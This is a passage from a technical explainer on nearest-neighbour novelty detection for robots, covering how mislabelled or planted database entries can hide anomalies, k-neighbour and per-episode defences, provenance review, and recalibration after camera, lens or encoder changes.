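An attacker who can influence what a robot stores can make unfamiliar situations look familiar without altering its images later, and a labelling mistake can do the same damage. Suppose somebody records a drone's aborted landing as a success, and a view of an occupied pad enters the database. If the score uses only the nearest neighbour, any view within the threshold distance of that entry now looks familiar. The next occupied pad has a similarity of 0.95 to the wrong entry, so the drone raises no alarm, even though the best match among the correct entries is only 0.78.

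If the score uses the fifth neighbour, silencing the alarm takes five wrong entries. With only four, the fifth-closest entry is a genuine one, with a similarity of at most 0.78, and the alarm still sounds. An average over five neighbours offers less protection, because four wrong entries at 0.95 and one genuine entry at 0.78 average 0.92. In general, hiding an anomaly from a k-th-neighbour score takes k wrong entries, minus any genuine entries already within the threshold distance.

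A camera recording 10 frames a second can produce five wrong entries in half a second, so one mislabelled episode may supply all k nearest neighbours. Engineers can prevent this by counting only the closest frame from each episode, so that the k neighbours come from k separate episodes.

A larger k lets the detector ignore a few wrong entries, but it also makes it ignore a few right ones, such as the three snowy scenes in the earlier example. In *TailedCore*, Jung, Park and colleagues (2025) measured a similar trade-off for filters that delete isolated entries. They made 10% of the training images defective and left some products with only four images each. On MVTec-AD, PatchCore, which keeps unusual patches, had an AUROC of 0.92 on the rare products but 0.71 on the common, contaminated ones. SoftPatch, which removes the most isolated 15% of patches before selection, scored 0.68 on the rare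 products and 0.98 on the common ones.

Their own method reached 0.96 and 0.95 by treating rare products separately. It uses whole-image embeddings to estimate how many images show the same product, and adds patches from images of rare products back after filtering. This works because whole-image embeddings differ a lot between products but barely change with a small defect. The method also assumes that the rare images are all normal, which is risky for a robot because its rarest recordings may include near misses.

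Compression can make contamination much worse. In *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection*, Chae, Wang and Qin (2026) made 5% of the training images defective and kept 1% of all patches. Greedy selection over-represented defective patches by a factor of 16 to 41, depending on the data and encoder. Random selection kept them roughly in proportion, and running greedy selection within each image limited the factor to about 3.

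They also tested a filter, CleanCon, which checks how well patches from other images can reproduce each image's patches. Keeping only the half of the images that scored best removed nearly all the contamination and improved defect location on average in every setting. Keeping 80% of the images worked even better in all 12 comparisons, although some contamination usually remained. The stricter filter had probably also discarded normal images that added useful variety.

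For robots, a support score like this seems better for choosing which entries a person should review first than for deleting entries automatically. An entry with no close match outside its own episode could be a rare success or a mistake, and the embedding alone is not enough to tell which.

A reviewer needs to know where each entry came from. For each one, engineers can store the original image, episode, time, robot, camera, encoder version and the reason someone classed the episode as a success. If a test anomaly passes unflagged, they can remove one episode at a time and rescore the anomaly to find which episode makes it look familiar. They should then delete all of that episode's entries, since its other frames may be just as misleading. If they compressed the database, they need to repeat the selection from the original data, because a wrong entry may have displaced a good one. Finally,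 they need to recalculate the threshold.

### New cameras, dirty lenses and new encoders

Changes to the robot's own equipment can disturb the scores even without an attacker. Two routine checks help identify the cause. The software can re-encode a few saved images and compare the results with their stored embeddings. The robot can also photograph a fixed object, such as its charging dock, under the same lighting each time.

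| Cause | Saved files | View of the dock | Scores during operation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New encoder | Change | Changes | Jump everywhere after the update | Re-encode the database and recalibrate |
| New camera | Same | Changes at once | Shift everywhere after installation | Record new nominal data and recalibrate |
| Dirty lens | Same | Changes, often gradually | Drift, or stay high in fixed parts of the image | Clean the lens |
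| New surroundings | Same | Same | Rise only in certain places | Review and add new experience |

Re-encoding the database doesn't help with a new camera, because the stored images came from the old camera. Engineers can photograph the same scenes with both cameras and measure how far the embeddings move. If none moves by more than 0.05, the proof guarantees that no score for those scenes changes by more than 0.05. Engineers can keep the old entries in that case, but they should recalibrate, since even a modest shift can cause many more false alarms. If the embeddings move a lot, the robot needs new nominal recordings.

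Changing a camera's settings can have a similar effect to changing its hardware. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) used a real camera to take pictures at different light sensitivities, shutter speeds and apertures. The leading OOD detectors of the time, which researchers had designed to recognise new kinds of content, did poorly on these pictures.

Dirt on a lens stays in the same part of the image while the scene moves, so a patch-based detector may show high distances at the same positions for minutes. A detector that uses one vector per image may show only a slow rise in its score, or even a fall if blur makes different scenes look alike. A database that updates itself is especially vulnerable, because it can gradually add dirty images until the dirt counts as normal. After cleaning the lens, engineers should remove any entries recorded while it was dirty.

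A separate camera check can catch such problems earlier. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) describes one for driver assistance that estimates the type, severity and location of image degradation from a single picture and aims to warn before object detection fails. Simple checks work for a narrow range of problems. Ma, Yan and Wu (2026), in *Clean-Reference Streaming Detection of Lens Occlusion and Photometric Transitions*, compared surveillance video with a clean reference and recorded no false alarms in about nine hours. On another dataset, their check caught 67% of the lens coverings it was designed for but under 2% of other kinds. Published accuracy can also be too high when test data overlaps with training data. Beránek, Diviš and Gruber (2025), in *Soiling detection for Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*,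 found this problem, called data leakage, in WoodScape, a dataset used for detecting dirty car cameras.

If a new encoder is unrelated to the old one, its embeddings will be nearly perpendicular to the stored ones, and almost every frame will raise an alarm. A fine-tuned version of the same network may cause a smaller shift that is easier to miss, so the check on saved files is useful. If engineers have re-encoded only part of the database, the situations in the remaining part will cause false alarms.

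Some engineers try to avoid re-encoding by learning a map from the new embedding space to the old one. *Drift-Adapter* (Vejendla, 2025) reported that such maps recovered 95–99% of the new encoder's search results. *When the Bill Falls* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reported worse results when judging maps by whether a search found relevant documents. For one typical upgrade, the best of five kinds of map reached 64% of the new encoder's performance, while keeping the old encoder gave 94.7%. Both studies concern search, but a novelty detector has even less room for error because it uses the distance itself. If a map misplaces an embedding by 0.1, the novelty score can be wrong by up to 0.1.

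The safer course is to keep the old encoder, database and threshold running while engineers build a new set from the original images. At 0.05 seconds per frame, re-encoding an hour of video recorded at 10 frames a second takes half an hour. Engineers can then run both detectors on routes held back for testing and on staged anomalies, and switch to the new encoder, database and threshold together. If the new detector does worse, they can switch all three back.
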